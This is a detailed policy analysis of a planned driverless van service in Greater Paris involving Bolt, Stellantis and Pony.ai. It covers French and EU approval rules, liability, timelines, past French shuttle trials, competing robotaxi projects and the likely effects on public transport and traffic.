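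Since 2019, French law has allowed companies to test a vehicle without a safety operator on board if a driver outside the vehicle supervises it and is ready at any moment to take control and bring it to safety. The minister may still want an operator on board for the first months of a particular trial.

A French permit for driverless tests appears to require someone outside the vehicle who can drive it, which is a problem for Pony.ai because the remote staff in Zagreb cannot drive the cars. The partners would have to either add a remote-driving function that EU rules would not let them use in regular service, or persuade the ministry that ordering the van to stop counts as taking control. In 2025, Idrac proposed widening the testing rules, notably for remote operation, a change that could remove the problem.

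Passengers may ride during a trial. Applicants state on the official questionnaire, also on WebLex, whether they will carry any, and the form restates the conditions that then apply. It is less clear whether passengers may be charged. The ordinance is about safety and neither allows nor forbids fares, but a company with a test permit must still follow the rules on selling transport. A company that runs private-hire cars (VTCs) has to register, and its drivers need a professional card. Bolt could probably meet those rules by employing licensed drivers as safety operators. Without an operator on board, paid rides would be much harder to fit into rules written for cars with drivers, so the partners need an answer from the ministry before they plan a driverless phase with fares.

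### Regular service under the 2021 rules

Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Décret no 2021-873 du 29 juin 2021* (2021) already sets rules for regular driverless services in France, and the government extended it to goods transport in 2024. It covers an "automated road transport system", meaning the vehicles, the remote-assistance equipment and the rules for operation and maintenance, on predefined routes or in a predefined zone. A robotaxi whose zone was a single municipality could pick people up anywhere in it, but could not take a passenger into the next municipality until the operator had shown that the service was safe there too.

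The whole system must be at least as safe as the existing situation or comparable services, for passengers, staff and everyone else on the road. This test sets no figure like Stellantis's 10⁻⁸, so its strictness depends largely on what the system is compared with. Bus passengers are safer per kilometre than people in cars, so the van would face a stricter test if the assessor compared it with a bus than with a VTC. If nothing comparable exists, a specific safety study can replace the comparison.

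Companies seek approval with three files. The first describes the technical system and its safety, the second applies the system to the chosen streets, and the third shows that the service is ready to open. An independent assessor gives an opinion on the files. The state approves assessors through its technical service for ski lifts and guided transport (STRMTG), which has long experience of cable cars and automatic metro lines. STRMTG can also see all the files and order extra tests before the opening.

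| Legal role | Main task | Likely holder in Greater Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Designs the technical system as a whole and sets its conditions of use | Stellantis or Pony.ai |
| Operator | Runs and maintains the service | Bolt or a contractor |
| Organiser | Responsible for the service and its opening | The operator, or Île-de-France Mobilités |
| Assessor | Gives an independent opinion on safety | Not announced |

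The organiser depends on the kind of service. It is Île-de-France Mobilités for public transport in the Paris region and the operator itself for a VTC-type service. Individual trips booked on Bolt's app look like a VTC-type service, while a shared van that feeds a station looks more like public transport. The "shared" service that the partners promise could be either.

Idrac expects the organisers to have the main say in whether a service opens. If Bolt ran a VTC-type service, it would apparently decide for itself whether to open, and the assessor would be the main outside check. If the service counted as public transport, Île-de-France Mobilités could refuse to open it. The Métropole has neither role under the decree, so it could not veto a commercial service that grew out of its own trial.

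The rules continue to apply after the service opens. Any change that alters the safety assessment counts as a "substantial modification". New software for predicting pedestrians' movements would probably count, unlike a new icon on the passenger screen. Since Pony.ai updates its software often, the partners need to agree with the assessor in advance which updates require a new review and how long each review may take.

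These rules have had little use. In 2022, the government estimated that France would have 100 to 500 automated services by 2030. According to Idrac, none had opened under the regime for regular services by the end of 2024. Idrac also warned that the first applicants would face significant costs in learning how to apply the regime. About 15 official guides now explain the method, but applicants cannot tell from them how an assessor will judge a particular van in a particular suburb. If the Greater Paris partners are among the first to apply, they will have few precedents to follow.

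### Who is liable when no one is driving

During the trial, the company that holds the experimental permit pays any traffic fines if the system was driving as intended. If the van injures a pedestrian and the company was at fault, prosecutors can charge it with causing the injury. The partners have not named a lead applicant, so it is unclear which of them would take this risk.

In regular service, criminal liability moves to the vehicle's manufacturer or its representative while the driving system is active, according to the official summary, Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Ordonnance n° 2021-443 du 14 avril 2021* (2021). Stellantis could therefore be prosecuted over a mistake by Pony.ai's software. Prosecutors would still have to prove a fault, such as putting vans into service with a known defect, because a collision is not a crime in itself. Stellantis would need enough access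 to the software and its records to defend itself. It could use a contract to make Pony.ai share the costs, but not the criminal liability.

Remote staff are legally responsible for their own offences. They must be authorised for the work and hold a driving licence for the type of vehicle they assist, even though they only send it instructions.

Under a 1985 French law on road accidents, the vehicle's insurer compensates injured pedestrians in almost every case, whoever was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from Stellantis or Pony.ai. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, should make such claims easier because it expressly treats software as a product.

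### EU approval of the van

The vans in a regular service, unlike those in a trial, need type approval. The main text for the driving system is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The manufacturer applies to the approval authority of a member state, which examines the manufacturer's safety documents, audits its safety management and has the vehicle tested. Other member states must then accept the approval, but they can still decide where driverless services may operate. A van approved in Germany would therefore need the French assessment before it carried paying passengers in Clichy.

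The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment of March 2026, clarifies that the manufacturer must have arrangements with every organisation involved in developing, building or deploying the driving system, so that all of them meet the safety-management rules. For Stellantis, that would include Pony.ai and probably Bolt. If Bolt's depot skipped a sensor check, it would be Stellantis's concern as well as Bolt's.

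The same amendment confirms the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year across the EU. The Commission lifted it only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. It had told a member of the European Parliament that it expected to lift the limit for the other uses by 2026 (Maran and Séjourné, 2025). Its officials later spoke of completing the Level 4 rules by 2027 (Connected Automated Driving, *Autonomous Vehicles*).

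The EU limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type should not delay the Greater Paris service. Bolt's 33 vehicles would use 2.2% of one year's allowance, and even 1,000 would fit within it. In *Authorisation of self-driving vehicles in the European Union* (Bonte and Tzitzikostas, 2026), the Commission described the limit as the biggest remaining barrier in the approval rules, but also as far above current deployment. The limit would matter for the 25,000 vehicles that Bolt and Lucid want for Europe, which would take nearly 17 years to register if they were all one type. It could also weaken Stellantis's case for a production line, since all its EU customers would share the same 1,500 registrations.

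The authority's capacity could cause more delay than the limit. The French vehicle-approval body had filled 30 of its 36 posts when the Ministère de la Transition écologique reported on its work in 2024, and only 47% of the staff were engineers. The staff issue hundreds of approvals a year for ordinary vehicles and would also have to learn to examine a driving system. Stellantis could apply in a country with more experience of such systems, but the French assessor would then have to rely on work done there.

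### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that sets common technical rules for vehicles voted for a regulation on automated driving systems. It will require manufacturers to present a safety case and run a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The regulation is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries concerned six months to object. The regulation will take effect as Regulation 185 at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

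Stellantis could then prepare one set of evidence for many countries, which matters more to a carmaker than to the Métropole. The Commission would still have to fit the UN regulation into EU approval law, and the regulation would not replace the French assessment of local streets. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring organisations and governs motor sport, welcomed the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not as proof that the technology is ready.

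### What the government promised, and what still blocks operators

The single contact point that the government promised in October could save the partners from sending the same file to several offices. It will help less if its staff only forward documents and the authorities still follow separate timetables.

The contents of the national approval framework, promised by mid-2027, are less clear. France cannot replace EU type approval with its own, but it could use its power under EU law to approve small numbers of vehicles for its own roads, which might be enough for a fleet of 33. It could also settle how EU approval and the French assessment fit together, which Idrac described in 2025 as unresolved. If the EU authority has already accepted the van's braking system, for example, the French assessor should be able to concentrate on whether the van brakes early enough at a particular school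 entrance in Clichy. Without a clear rule, Stellantis may have to prove the same thing to both.

A new government could also delay or change the promised framework after France's presidential election, due in April 2027.

Kapela reported that companies at the October conference wanted rules that were less rigid and differed less between countries, as well as a route to commercial approval. Some also pointed to a gap in the UN rules for shuttles with fewer than ten places that carry standing passengers. The gap affects the small shuttles that French transport authorities prefer, but it should not affect a Stellantis van if all its passengers are seated.

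Gilles Taussin, head of innovation at the Paris transport operator RATP, said that after several experiments he needed an approved Level 4 vehicle. The problem is partly one of supply, because EU rules have allowed such approvals since 2022 and Idrac listed the lack of industrially produced vehicles among the obstacles. A lighter approval procedure would not help RATP if no manufacturer had a suitable vehicle to submit. An approved Stellantis van would help, and RATP could then become a customer.

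### Working back from 2028 and 2030

The table gives the deadline for each decision. The earliest deadlines apply if the trial starts in January 2028 and "by 2030" means before that year begins. The latest apply if the trial starts in December 2028 and the service opens in December 2030. No comparable French service has been through the whole process, so the intervals are assumptions: just over six months from application to trial, a year for type approval, and six months for the final safety assessment. Luxembourg's permit took effect about five months after the launch there.

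| Decision or event | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| **Trial starts** | January 2028 | December 2028 |
| Minister issues the permit | December 2027 | November 2028 |
| Partners file a complete application | June 2027 | May 2028 |
| Partners settle the routes, the applicant and the driving-system supplier | March 2027 | February 2028 |
| **Regular paid service opens** | December 2029 | December 2030 |
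| Van has type approval, and the assessor receives the final safety file | June 2029 | June 2030 |
| Stellantis applies for type approval | June 2028 | June 2029 |
| Partners fix the van's design and choose the organiser and assessor | December 2027 | December 2028 |

To start in January 2028, the partners would have to agree on routes and confirm Pony.ai or another supplier in less than four months. A start in the second half of 2028 looks more realistic. The partners do not need the government's new framework to start, because the experimental permit already exists.

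The regular service needs the framework. If it arrives in mid-2027 as promised, Stellantis will have between one and two years to adapt its application. A one-year delay would leave no spare time in the earliest schedule.

The design deadline is a bigger difficulty. Stellantis and Pony.ai fix the van's design a month before the trial carries anyone on the earliest schedule, and in the month the trial starts on the latest. The best combination, a trial from January 2028 and a service from December 2030, gives them 11 months of results before the deadline. Each month of delay to the trial removes a month of results unless the service is delayed too. After the deadline, the trial can still influence the choice of streets, the hours and the work of the remote staff. But if it showed that the van needed another sensor near the ground, Stellantis would have to reopen its application.

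### The case for lighter rules

European companies cannot gain experience while they wait for permission. Hervé de Tréglodé, a specialist in autonomous transport, told the news agency AFP that American and Chinese companies do not test for six months and then stop. "They roll out in a neighborhood, remove the safety driver ...", he said (China Daily, *Europe gives green light to driverless cars*, 2026). Clément Beaune, the French planning commissioner, has criticised the EU for lagging behind (Business Recorder), and the deputy Philippe Juvin asked the government about France's industrial decline in the field (*Souveraineté industrielle européenne et avenir du véhicule autonome*).

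If driverless vans in France had as few serious crashes as Waymo's vehicles have had in the United States, each year of delay from duplicate paperwork would also lead to some avoidable injuries, and possibly deaths. This argument is much weaker for Pony.ai's system in a Stellantis van, because the combination is unproven and the approval process is one of the ways to find out how safe it is.

Companies have a stronger case when they object to repeating work. Idrac suggests "incremental and cumulative validation", in which earlier evidence still counts as a service grows. After approval for Clichy, the operator would need new evidence only for what is different in the next municipality, such as a tramway or a steep hill. Without this, expanding from five municipalities to 30 by 2030 could involve 25 new assessments of largely the same system. Katanich reports in *Robotaxis are coming to Europe*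 that France and the other countries behind the June declaration on cross-border tests also agreed to work on common approval principles.

### The case for keeping them strict

A mistake in approval spreads quickly because every van with the same software can make the same error, whereas human drivers make different ones. Mutual recognition of approvals adds to the risk, because a lenient authority in one country can let a system into others. The European Transport Safety Council made a similar objection in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), which criticised the prospect of EU-wide permission for Tesla's driver assistance based on a single national approval. Tesla's system still relies on a driver, so the objection is stronger for vans with nobody on board to correct an error.

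Strict rules can protect the companies as well. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a little over a year later. A similar crash in one of the five municipalities could end the Greater Paris project and lead mayors elsewhere to refuse projects like it. A six-month delay while an assessor has a fault corrected would harm Bolt far less.

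Some people want strict rules for reasons other than safety. Matagne (2026), in a note for the government's planning body, argues that autonomous vehicles will bring their full benefits only if public authorities plan them as collective transport first. Safety approval is poorly suited to this, since even a perfectly safe robotaxi can add to congestion. Authorities that want to limit the number of vehicles or require shared trips need separate powers, particularly over a VTC-type service that organises itself.

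Lighter procedures are largely compatible with a strict safety standard. France could set deadlines for replies, accept evidence already examined under EU rules and allow a service to grow in stages, while still requiring the van to be at least as safe as the transport it replaces. Removing the independent assessor would be harder to justify, especially if Bolt itself can decide to open the service.

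## Other driverless projects in France, past and planned

French companies and authorities have tested automated vehicles, mostly slow electric shuttles, for about a decade, but have not opened a regular driverless service. Three projects now compete with or resemble the Bolt plan. One also uses Stellantis vehicles, and another is planned for Clichy, in the part of the suburbs where Bolt wants to start.

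### What the earlier trials found

Kapela reported that more than half of the roughly 200 experiments since 2018 were in public transport. The state supported this work with grants of around €95 million from one investment programme and about €60 million from its successor by 2024. Idrac judged that the authorities learned most from the trials about how people use and accept the vehicles, and much less about their wider effects or business models. The Greater Paris partners want to study both, so they have little French evidence to build on.

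The best-known trial began on 3 July 2017 at La Défense, the office district west of Paris. The transport operator Keolis ran three shuttles made by the French company Navya along a pedestrian esplanade. Metro Magazine's *Keolis launches electric autonomous shuttle pilot in Paris business district* describes a free service for the first and last mile of journeys, in a district that 500,000 people travel to and from every day. Each shuttle had 11 seats and standing room for four. According to Railway Gazette, the shuttles averaged 7 km/h and ran every 10 minutes at peak times.

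Both publications reported that the shuttles had no staff on board. This was probably planned but did not become lasting practice, because Kapela wrote in September 2026 that no shuttle or robotaxi in France had yet run without an operator on board.

More than 30,000 people rode the shuttles in the first six months. In a September 2017 survey, 97% of respondents were satisfied and 88% wanted to ride again, Highways Magazine reported. But only 11,865 people rode between June 2018 and May 2019, about 33 a day and 80% fewer per month than initially. The trial ended after two years because the authorities found the overall results unsatisfactory, according to IO+'s *Self-driving buses*.

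The shuttles were too slow to be useful for most trips. A person walking at 5 km/h covers a kilometre in 12 minutes. The shuttle took 8.6 minutes, plus an average wait of five minutes at peak times for passengers who arrived at random. Walking was quicker for any trip under about 1.5 km. Early riders may have enjoyed the novelty and said so in the survey, then walked the next time. For Greater Paris, the number of people who keep using the vans after the first few months would be better evidence than a satisfaction score.

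Île-de-France Mobilités tried driverless shuttles again in Saint-Quentin-en-Yvelines, south-west of Paris, from March 2021 to June 2022. It spent €2.4 million on line 490, which linked a railway station to a business area. Keolis again used three Navya shuttles, this time in general traffic. The local authority, SQY, spent another €100,000 adapting 1.6 km of road (SQY, 2024).

This was the first such project in which the operator committed to a standard of service, and Keolis met it. The shuttles were available almost 100% of the time. However, they averaged 7.8 km/h including stops, half the speed of a bus, and never exceeded 20 km/h. A 1.6 km trip would take about 12 minutes by shuttle, six by bus and 19 on foot. The contract also included Navya's newer Evo model, which never arrived.

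In the passenger survey, 93% thought autonomous transport was the future, but 58% would choose an ordinary bus over a shuttle with the same characteristics. Even if the shuttle offered a shorter wait but no shorter journey overall, 52% preferred the bus. SQY concluded that the shuttle performed too poorly to replace a bus.

SQY's results do not show how often staff took control. A trial on an industrial estate at Carros, near Nice, gives some idea of how much human driving these projects needed. According to Chaire Territoires & Navettes Autonomes' *Expérimentation de Navette Autonome* (2023), the shuttle drove 1,276 km in late 2022, including just over 250 km (about a fifth) in autonomous mode. Some of the rest may have been preparation or trips to the depot. The shuttle carried 73 people on 58 trips.

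Idrac reports that during the trials, other drivers often did not understand why a vehicle kept such wide safety margins or slowed down near roadworks and pedestrians. Some complained and others broke traffic rules. A driver who overtakes a van that has slowed down on a narrow street in Clichy could cause a crash that does not involve the van, so the evaluator should look for such cases in the recordings.

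### Faster vehicles since then

The biggest visible change is speed. A shuttle that brakes gently enough for standing passengers, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 5 metres to stop from 20 km/h, 32 metres from 50 km/h and 104 metres from 90 km/h. A faster shuttle therefore has to recognise obstacles from much further away, and its software has to predict other vehicles' movements further ahead. Better sensors and more powerful computers have made this possible.

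Two electric minibuses have carried passengers on the A10 motorway south of Paris since March 2026. They travel at up to 90 km/h and covered 40,000 km in six months, according to Caradisiac's *Première mondiale sur l'A10* (2026), or about 110 km a day each. VINCI Autoroutes' *Navette autonome sur autoroute* calls the service the first of its kind in the world. Caradisiac calls the minibuses driverless, but if Kapela is right about French shuttles, they still had an operator on board. A motorway also has no pedestrians, traffic lights or oncoming traffic, so this record is little evidence of how such vehicles would perform on suburban streets.

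Renault's two automated minibuses are closer to the Greater Paris plan because they run in a town, Châteauroux in central France. They took their first passengers on 2 December 2026 after three years of development (Ficca, 2026, *Renault fait rouler ses premiers minibus autonomes électriques en France*). Stellantis and Pony.ai agreed to work together in October 2025, leaving 27 to 38 months before a start in 2028. Pony.ai begins with a more mature driving system, but a start late in the year would fit Renault's experience better.

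### Wayve, Stellantis, Nvidia and Uber

On the day of the Bolt announcement, Stellantis also presented a collaboration with Wayve and Nvidia to deploy driverless vehicles in France and then across the EU. Stellantis would supply the L4-Ready Platform, Wayve the driving software and Nvidia the computers. Popa (2026) pointed out in *Wayve, Stellantis and Nvidia team up with France on self-driving cars* that the companies gave no launch date, fleet size or cities. Kapela called the Bolt plan the more concrete of the two.

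Uber's role is also unclear. Kapela lists it as a full partner that will contribute its ride-hailing network, but the companies' joint statement, as summarised in Radiocor's *Stellantis*, names Wayve, Nvidia, Stellantis and the French government without Uber. Uber's involvement is plausible because it had already signed an agreement with Stellantis and Wayve in June, though that agreement is non-binding, according to WebWire.

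The partners have given dates for related projects, but none is a driverless service in France. *Robotaxis* (Kapela, 2026) reports that Wayve and Uber planned to operate in London, Tokyo and ten other cities by the end of 2026. Their London rides began in September with a safety driver in every car. Stellantis and Wayve also plan to launch hands-free Level 2 driving in private cars in 2028, starting in North America.

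The French government supports the project, but its exact contribution is unclear. Local transport partners, not yet named, are supposed to lead talks with cities and unions. Until the companies name a city, no local authority has an obvious reason to prepare.

### How Wayve drives without a detailed map

Most robotaxi companies begin by mapping their service area. Survey vehicles record every street with lidar, and engineers turn the recordings into a three-dimensional map, accurate to a few centimetres, that includes lanes, kerbs, stop lines and traffic lights. The robotaxi compares what its sensors detect with this map to work out its exact position. Detection, prediction and planning are then separate steps.

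Wayve trains a neural network to do most of this work in one step, from sensor data to a driving path. Engineers call this end-to-end learning. In its simplest form, the network learns from recordings of human drivers by minimising

$$\sum_t \lVert f_\theta(o_t) - a_t \rVert^2,$$

where $o_t$ is what the sensors recorded at moment $t$, $a_t$ is the path the driver then took, and $f_\theta(o_t)$ is the path the network would have chosen. Training adjusts the network's internal values, $\theta$, until its choices are close to the drivers'. Nobody has to write a rule for each situation.

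A network trained only to copy good drivers has few examples of how to recover from drifting towards the kerb, because good drivers rarely drift. If the network drifts slightly, it enters situations that were less common in its training, where it may make larger errors. Developers deal with this by adding simulated mistakes and training the network to correct them.

The two methods handle roadworks differently. If cones lead traffic onto the wrong side of the road, the street no longer matches the detailed map, and a system that uses one needs a way to decide whether to follow the map or the cones. Wayve's network has no such map, so it avoids this conflict, and it may follow the cones correctly if it has learned from enough similar scenes. But if it makes a mistake, engineers may struggle to find the cause because they cannot point to one faulty rule. They can retrain the network with more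 examples, but then have to check that it has not become worse at something else.

The commercial attraction is faster expansion. Kapela quotes Nourie Boraie, Wayve's head of European policy, as saying that the software adapts to a new city "exactly" as a professional driver would. Wayve's record does not yet support such a strong claim. By June 2026, the company had been training vehicles in London for eight years, and its cars there still carry safety drivers. The software may handle an unfamiliar city well enough for a supervised drive, but a driverless service has to be reliable in situations that occur once in thousands of hours.

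Avoiding maps would also save little in a small trial, because a survey car could record all the streets of a suburb as small as Clichy in a few days. It would save more across 30 municipalities, especially because somebody has to update the maps whenever a junction changes. Even without maps, Wayve would still need the French safety assessment of the chosen streets.

### G7 and Milla in Clichy

The taxi company G7 and the driving-system developer Milla plan to put ten vehicles into service in Clichy in 2028 and hope to have about 100 by 2030. The municipality is a partner. *Clichy veut des robotaxis* (Olivier, 2026) lists the intended trips as reaching a station without a car, getting home from the metro, and travelling when walking has become difficult. Rides without anyone at the wheel would come later.

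G7 has nearly 10,000 affiliated drivers in the Paris region and carries more than 30 million passengers a year. It could send a driver when a trip goes beyond the areas or conditions the automated vehicles are designed for, and Bolt and Uber could do the same with their own drivers. Milla is much smaller. According to Nos Alpes, it was founded in 2017 and combines a software and robotics company with a builder of racing cars. Its fleet is far smaller than Pony.ai's, and expanding from ten vehicles to 100 in two years would test its manufacturing as well as its software.

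G7 and Milla have an advantage in seeking European money because Milla is French and would not face the restriction that threatens Pony.ai. On 31 October, Olivier said their European application was still in preparation. The ADACities call had closed 11 days earlier, so they may be aiming for the Horizon grant, which is still open.

### The regional shuttles

Île-de-France Mobilités announced its own project on 10 September 2026. Its president, Valérie Pécresse, presented shared shuttles as an alternative to robotaxis, which she fears would put more cars on the road. Each shuttle would have room for eight to 12 people. Passengers would book a shuttle and travel with Navigo, the region's ordinary transport card.

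The first shuttle is due in early 2028 around Paris-Saclay, a research and business area south-west of Paris that includes Saint-Quentin-en-Yvelines, where line 490 ran. Kapela reports plans for more than 20 shuttles during 2028 and 2029 and more than 100 by 2030. They would later serve thinly populated outer suburbs where about two million people live, to help night workers, older people and young workers without a car. Renault Group's *Paris-Saclay Autonomous Lab* describes an earlier plan for a night shuttle in the area, running from Massy station between 12:30 and 3 a.m.

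The regional project has a budget of €20 million a year for vehicles, maintenance and a remote supervision centre. With 100 shuttles, that is €200,000 per shuttle per year. Line 490 cost Île-de-France Mobilités about €640,000 per shuttle per year, so the regional project has to cost less than a third as much. A safety operator on board for 12 hours a day would take nearly half the budget. Idrac expects automation to lower the cost of public transport, but only if there are enough services to share the cost of supervision.

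The schedule looks optimistic, because Île-de-France Mobilités will not invite bids until 2027. Even if it invites them in January, it will have about a year to choose a supplier, prepare the first vehicle and obtain a permit. It also risks ordering vehicles that are not ready, as it did with the Evo shuttles. It would prefer a European supplier that offers the vehicle and the driving system together. Milla might fit, and SQY had already chosen Milla's technology for a planned lunchtime service at up to 50 km/h. Stellantis would have to bid with Pony.ai or Wayve.

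### The four plans compared

| | Bolt and Stellantis | Wayve, Stellantis, Nvidia and Uber | G7 and Milla | Île-de-France Mobilités |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Up to five north-western suburbs | France, no city named | Clichy | Paris-Saclay, then outer suburbs |
| Operator | Not named, probably Bolt | Local partners, not named | Probably G7 | Not chosen |
| Driving system | Pony.ai, as a potential provider | Wayve | Milla | Not chosen, tender in 2027 |
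| First fleet | Up to 33 | Not announced | 10 | 1, then more than 20 |
| Start | 2028 | Not announced | 2028 | Early 2028 |
| Aim for 2030 | Around 30 municipalities | None announced | About 100 vehicles | More than 100 shuttles |
| Public role | The Métropole chooses uses and oversees evaluation | National government gives support | Municipality is a partner | Transport authority organises and pays |

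Île-de-France Mobilités has the strongest public commitment, since it controls the budget, the tickets and the connections with other services, but it has no vehicle or driving system. Bolt has the most experienced potential supplier but a weaker link to public transport. G7 and Milla have been the most specific about locations and numbers, but they have the least evidence that their technology can work at that scale.

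Waymo could become another competitor. Lellouche (2026) reported in *Waymo et ses taxis autonomes bientôt en France ?* that the company registered subsidiaries in France, Germany and Spain in June 2026. Registering a company is cheap, so this shows interest in France more than a decision to launch there.

### Why Stellantis supplies both Bolt and Uber

Stellantis wants to sell vehicles to any company that runs robotaxis, much as it already sells vans to competing delivery firms. Backup brakes and steering are expensive to develop, and two customers can share that cost. Anne-Laure Vincke, Stellantis's head of innovation, told the October conference that the carmaker, the technology supplier and the service operator must all be able to make a profit.

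Working with both Pony.ai and Wayve also protects Stellantis if one driving system fails. If each had a 40% chance of being ready for driverless service in France by 2030, and those chances were independent, Stellantis would have a 64% chance of at least one working system. The real benefit is smaller because both depend on the same Stellantis platform and French approvals. The suppliers also face different political risks, and the US ban on Chinese-controlled driving software makes Wayve the more useful partner there.

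The partners are also hedging by making deals with other companies. Bolt has its agreement with Lucid, Uber offers rides in Pony.ai's cars in Zagreb, and Wayve signed a production deal with Mercedes-Benz in September, according to *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (Lambert, 2026). A firm order for vehicles would therefore be better evidence of commitment than another partnership.

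If Stellantis runs short of engineers, it may give Wayve priority over Bolt. Wayve's software is also meant for Stellantis's private cars, a far larger market than 33 vans. *Stellantis et Wayve* (Tessier, 2026) reports that Stellantis's chief executive expects the partnership with Wayve to cut the cost and time of developing driver assistance. Bolt could ask for a delivery date and a dedicated engineering team in its contract.

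### Several small fleets in the same suburbs

The projects may overlap little in 2028. The regional shuttles start on the other side of Paris, and Wayve's project has no city. Only G7 and Bolt are likely to operate in the same area, and only if Bolt's partners include Clichy or a neighbouring municipality.

Splitting vehicles between two apps would lengthen waits, but not by much in such a small place. If free vehicles are scattered at random with a density of $\rho$ per square kilometre, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one is

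$$d = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

With five free vehicles in Clichy's three square kilometres, $d$ is about 390 metres. If a second company had five more and passengers could book from both, $d$ would fall to 270 metres, shortening the wait by well under a minute. Over an area ten times as large, with the same number of vehicles, the wait would be around two minutes shorter.

Fixed costs are a bigger problem. Even a fleet of ten vehicles needs a control centre, and keeping two people on duty there for 12 hours a day takes nearly five full-time employees. The same team might manage several times as many vehicles. Idrac recommends that transport services share supervision. This would be hard for competitors with different driving systems, but they might be able to share tasks such as recovering stranded vehicles or answering passengers' calls.

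Small fleets also take a long time to produce safety evidence. G7's ten vehicles would need nine years without any injury to show that they were safer than average French drivers, over three times as long as Bolt's 33 vehicles would need. The evaluators could not simply combine the two fleets' records, because a safe year with Pony.ai's software is only weak evidence that Milla's is safe.

Running two fleets on the same streets would still be a rare chance to compare driving systems. If both have trouble at the same junction, the road layout is a likely cause, whereas a problem in only one fleet is for its developer to fix. The municipality would also have an alternative if a supplier failed, as Navya did when it went into receivership in 2023.

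The comparison works only if both companies count events the same way. One might record every time a safety operator touches the wheel, and the other only those times when a crash seemed likely. Idrac proposes voluntarily pooling lessons from trials, but rivals have little incentive to publish their mistakes. Clichy belongs to the Métropole, so before either fleet starts, the two authorities could agree on common definitions and make reporting a condition of their support.

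## Effects on public transport, traffic and drivers

Thirty-three vans are too few to affect traffic or drivers' incomes across Greater Paris. Several thousand could affect both, and would probably add to traffic and draw passengers away from buses unless people shared them or used them mainly to reach stations. In their release, the Métropole du Grand Paris, Bolt and Stellantis promise to assess "how autonomous vehicles could complement" existing transport. They do not expressly promise to assess whether the vans would compete with it, although one of their evaluation headings, "mobility impacts", could cover that.

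### What passengers would otherwise have used

The closest French evidence comes from a survey of VTC users by the environment agency ADEME. When asked how they would have travelled without the service, 33% answered public transport. In 81% of the trips they described, both ends were within 400 metres of a bus stop, and in 63% a single bus would have connected them. Only 22% of trips had no alternative. *Transport public particulier de personnes à l'ère des plateformes et du VTC* (Babeau, 2026) reports these results. Babeau wrote it for the think tank Institut Sapiens with support from the taxi industry body UNIT, which has an interest in limiting VTCs.

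A stop 400 metres away is little help if the next bus comes in 50 minutes, and ADEME found that VTCs complement public transport at night. Taxis serve a similar need. A quarter of taxi trips in the Paris region took place at night, against 5% of trips by all modes, according to Thomas and Seng (2019), in *Éléments relatifs aux données concernant les déplacements réalisés, en Île-de-France, en taxis*. The data are from 2010, but they support the partners' interest in off-peak journeys. They also imply that a service open all day would make most of its trips while the buses are running.

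Californian results are less favourable still. Researchers at the University of California, Davis found that 47% of Uber and Lyft trips replaced public transport, a shared car, walking or cycling, and almost 6% were trips that passengers would not otherwise have made, according to Streetsblog California's *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options* (2024). The San Francisco news site 48 Hills reports that public transport was the mode they replaced most often. The survey dates from 2018 and 2019, and many Californians have worse public transport than people in Clichy. Better buses could make Greater Paris residents less likely to book a van, but a larger share of those who did would be switching from a bus.

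Evidence from robotaxis themselves is thin, because the figures Waymo publishes in California do not show how its passengers would otherwise have travelled. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) uses email receipts to compare Uber customers who started using Waymo with those who never tried it. The adopters took 13.8% fewer Uber trips a year later, but the other customers also took 13.2% fewer. The adopters' total rides, including Waymo, rose by 11%. Many of their Waymo trips therefore seem to have been extra journeys or to have replaced something other than an Uber, such as a bus or their own car. But there were only 268 adopters, all unusually heavy users, and their habits might have changed without Waymo.

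The type of trip also matters. *Substitution or Complement* (2025) compares ride-hailing trips with the public transport available for the same journeys. Where the average ride took 10 to 18 minutes, relatively few arriving passengers had a good public transport alternative, but the share who did rose sharply as the average approached 30 minutes. Short rides to a station are therefore a better choice for the trial than rides across several suburbs. But a company that follows demand may not choose such rides. *Examining the determinants of robotaxi demand in San Francisco* found more robotaxi trips in walkable areas with many jobs and a mix of land uses, which are usually the places buses serve best.

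### Whether people would give up their cars

The best argument that a large driverless fleet could reduce traffic is that passengers who sell their cars also stop making all their other trips in them. There is some evidence for this in the Paris region.

Bekka, Louvet and Adoue (2019), in *L'impact des VTC sur la démotorisation*, surveyed 1,966 Uber customers in 2017. About 17% had given up a household car without replacing it since Uber arrived. Uber was a major reason, usually alongside others, for about a quarter of those who had done so in the previous four years. They estimated that giving up these cars avoided 1.5 to 3 million km of driving a day, while Uber's drivers added 2.4 million km, including the time between passengers. By these estimates, the net effect on the region's traffic was between a 0.6% fall and a 0.9% rise.

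Uber sent out the survey and supplied the mileage, and people's explanations of why they sold a car four years ago are not very reliable. The researchers also warn against applying their result to another time or place. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every new vehicle on Bolt's app would make congestion worse. The 2028 trial cannot test this, because few households would sell a car because of a temporary service with six or seven vans in their town.

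### Empty driving and the 5 km trip

Robotaxis drive empty to reach their passengers and wait between bookings, although they have no driver to take home. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* covers 13.8 million Waymo trips in California between August 2023 and December 2025. The cars had a passenger on board for 54% of the distance. This share rose from 36% in the first month and has stayed between 55% and 57% since mid-2025, so the cars still drive 43% to 45% of the distance empty. VTCs in France drive a similar share empty, 40% to 50% according to Babeau.

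A bigger fleet put cars closer to the next passenger, and the gap between trips fell to about 18 minutes by the end of 2025. But the distance they drove while waiting for a booking showed no clear trend. Abdelhalim told Streetsblog SF's *Why, Robot* (2026) that robotaxis set out from depots and have to spread across the service area, whereas human drivers start from home. The Greater Paris partners could avoid some of this driving by reserving places near stations for the vans to wait.

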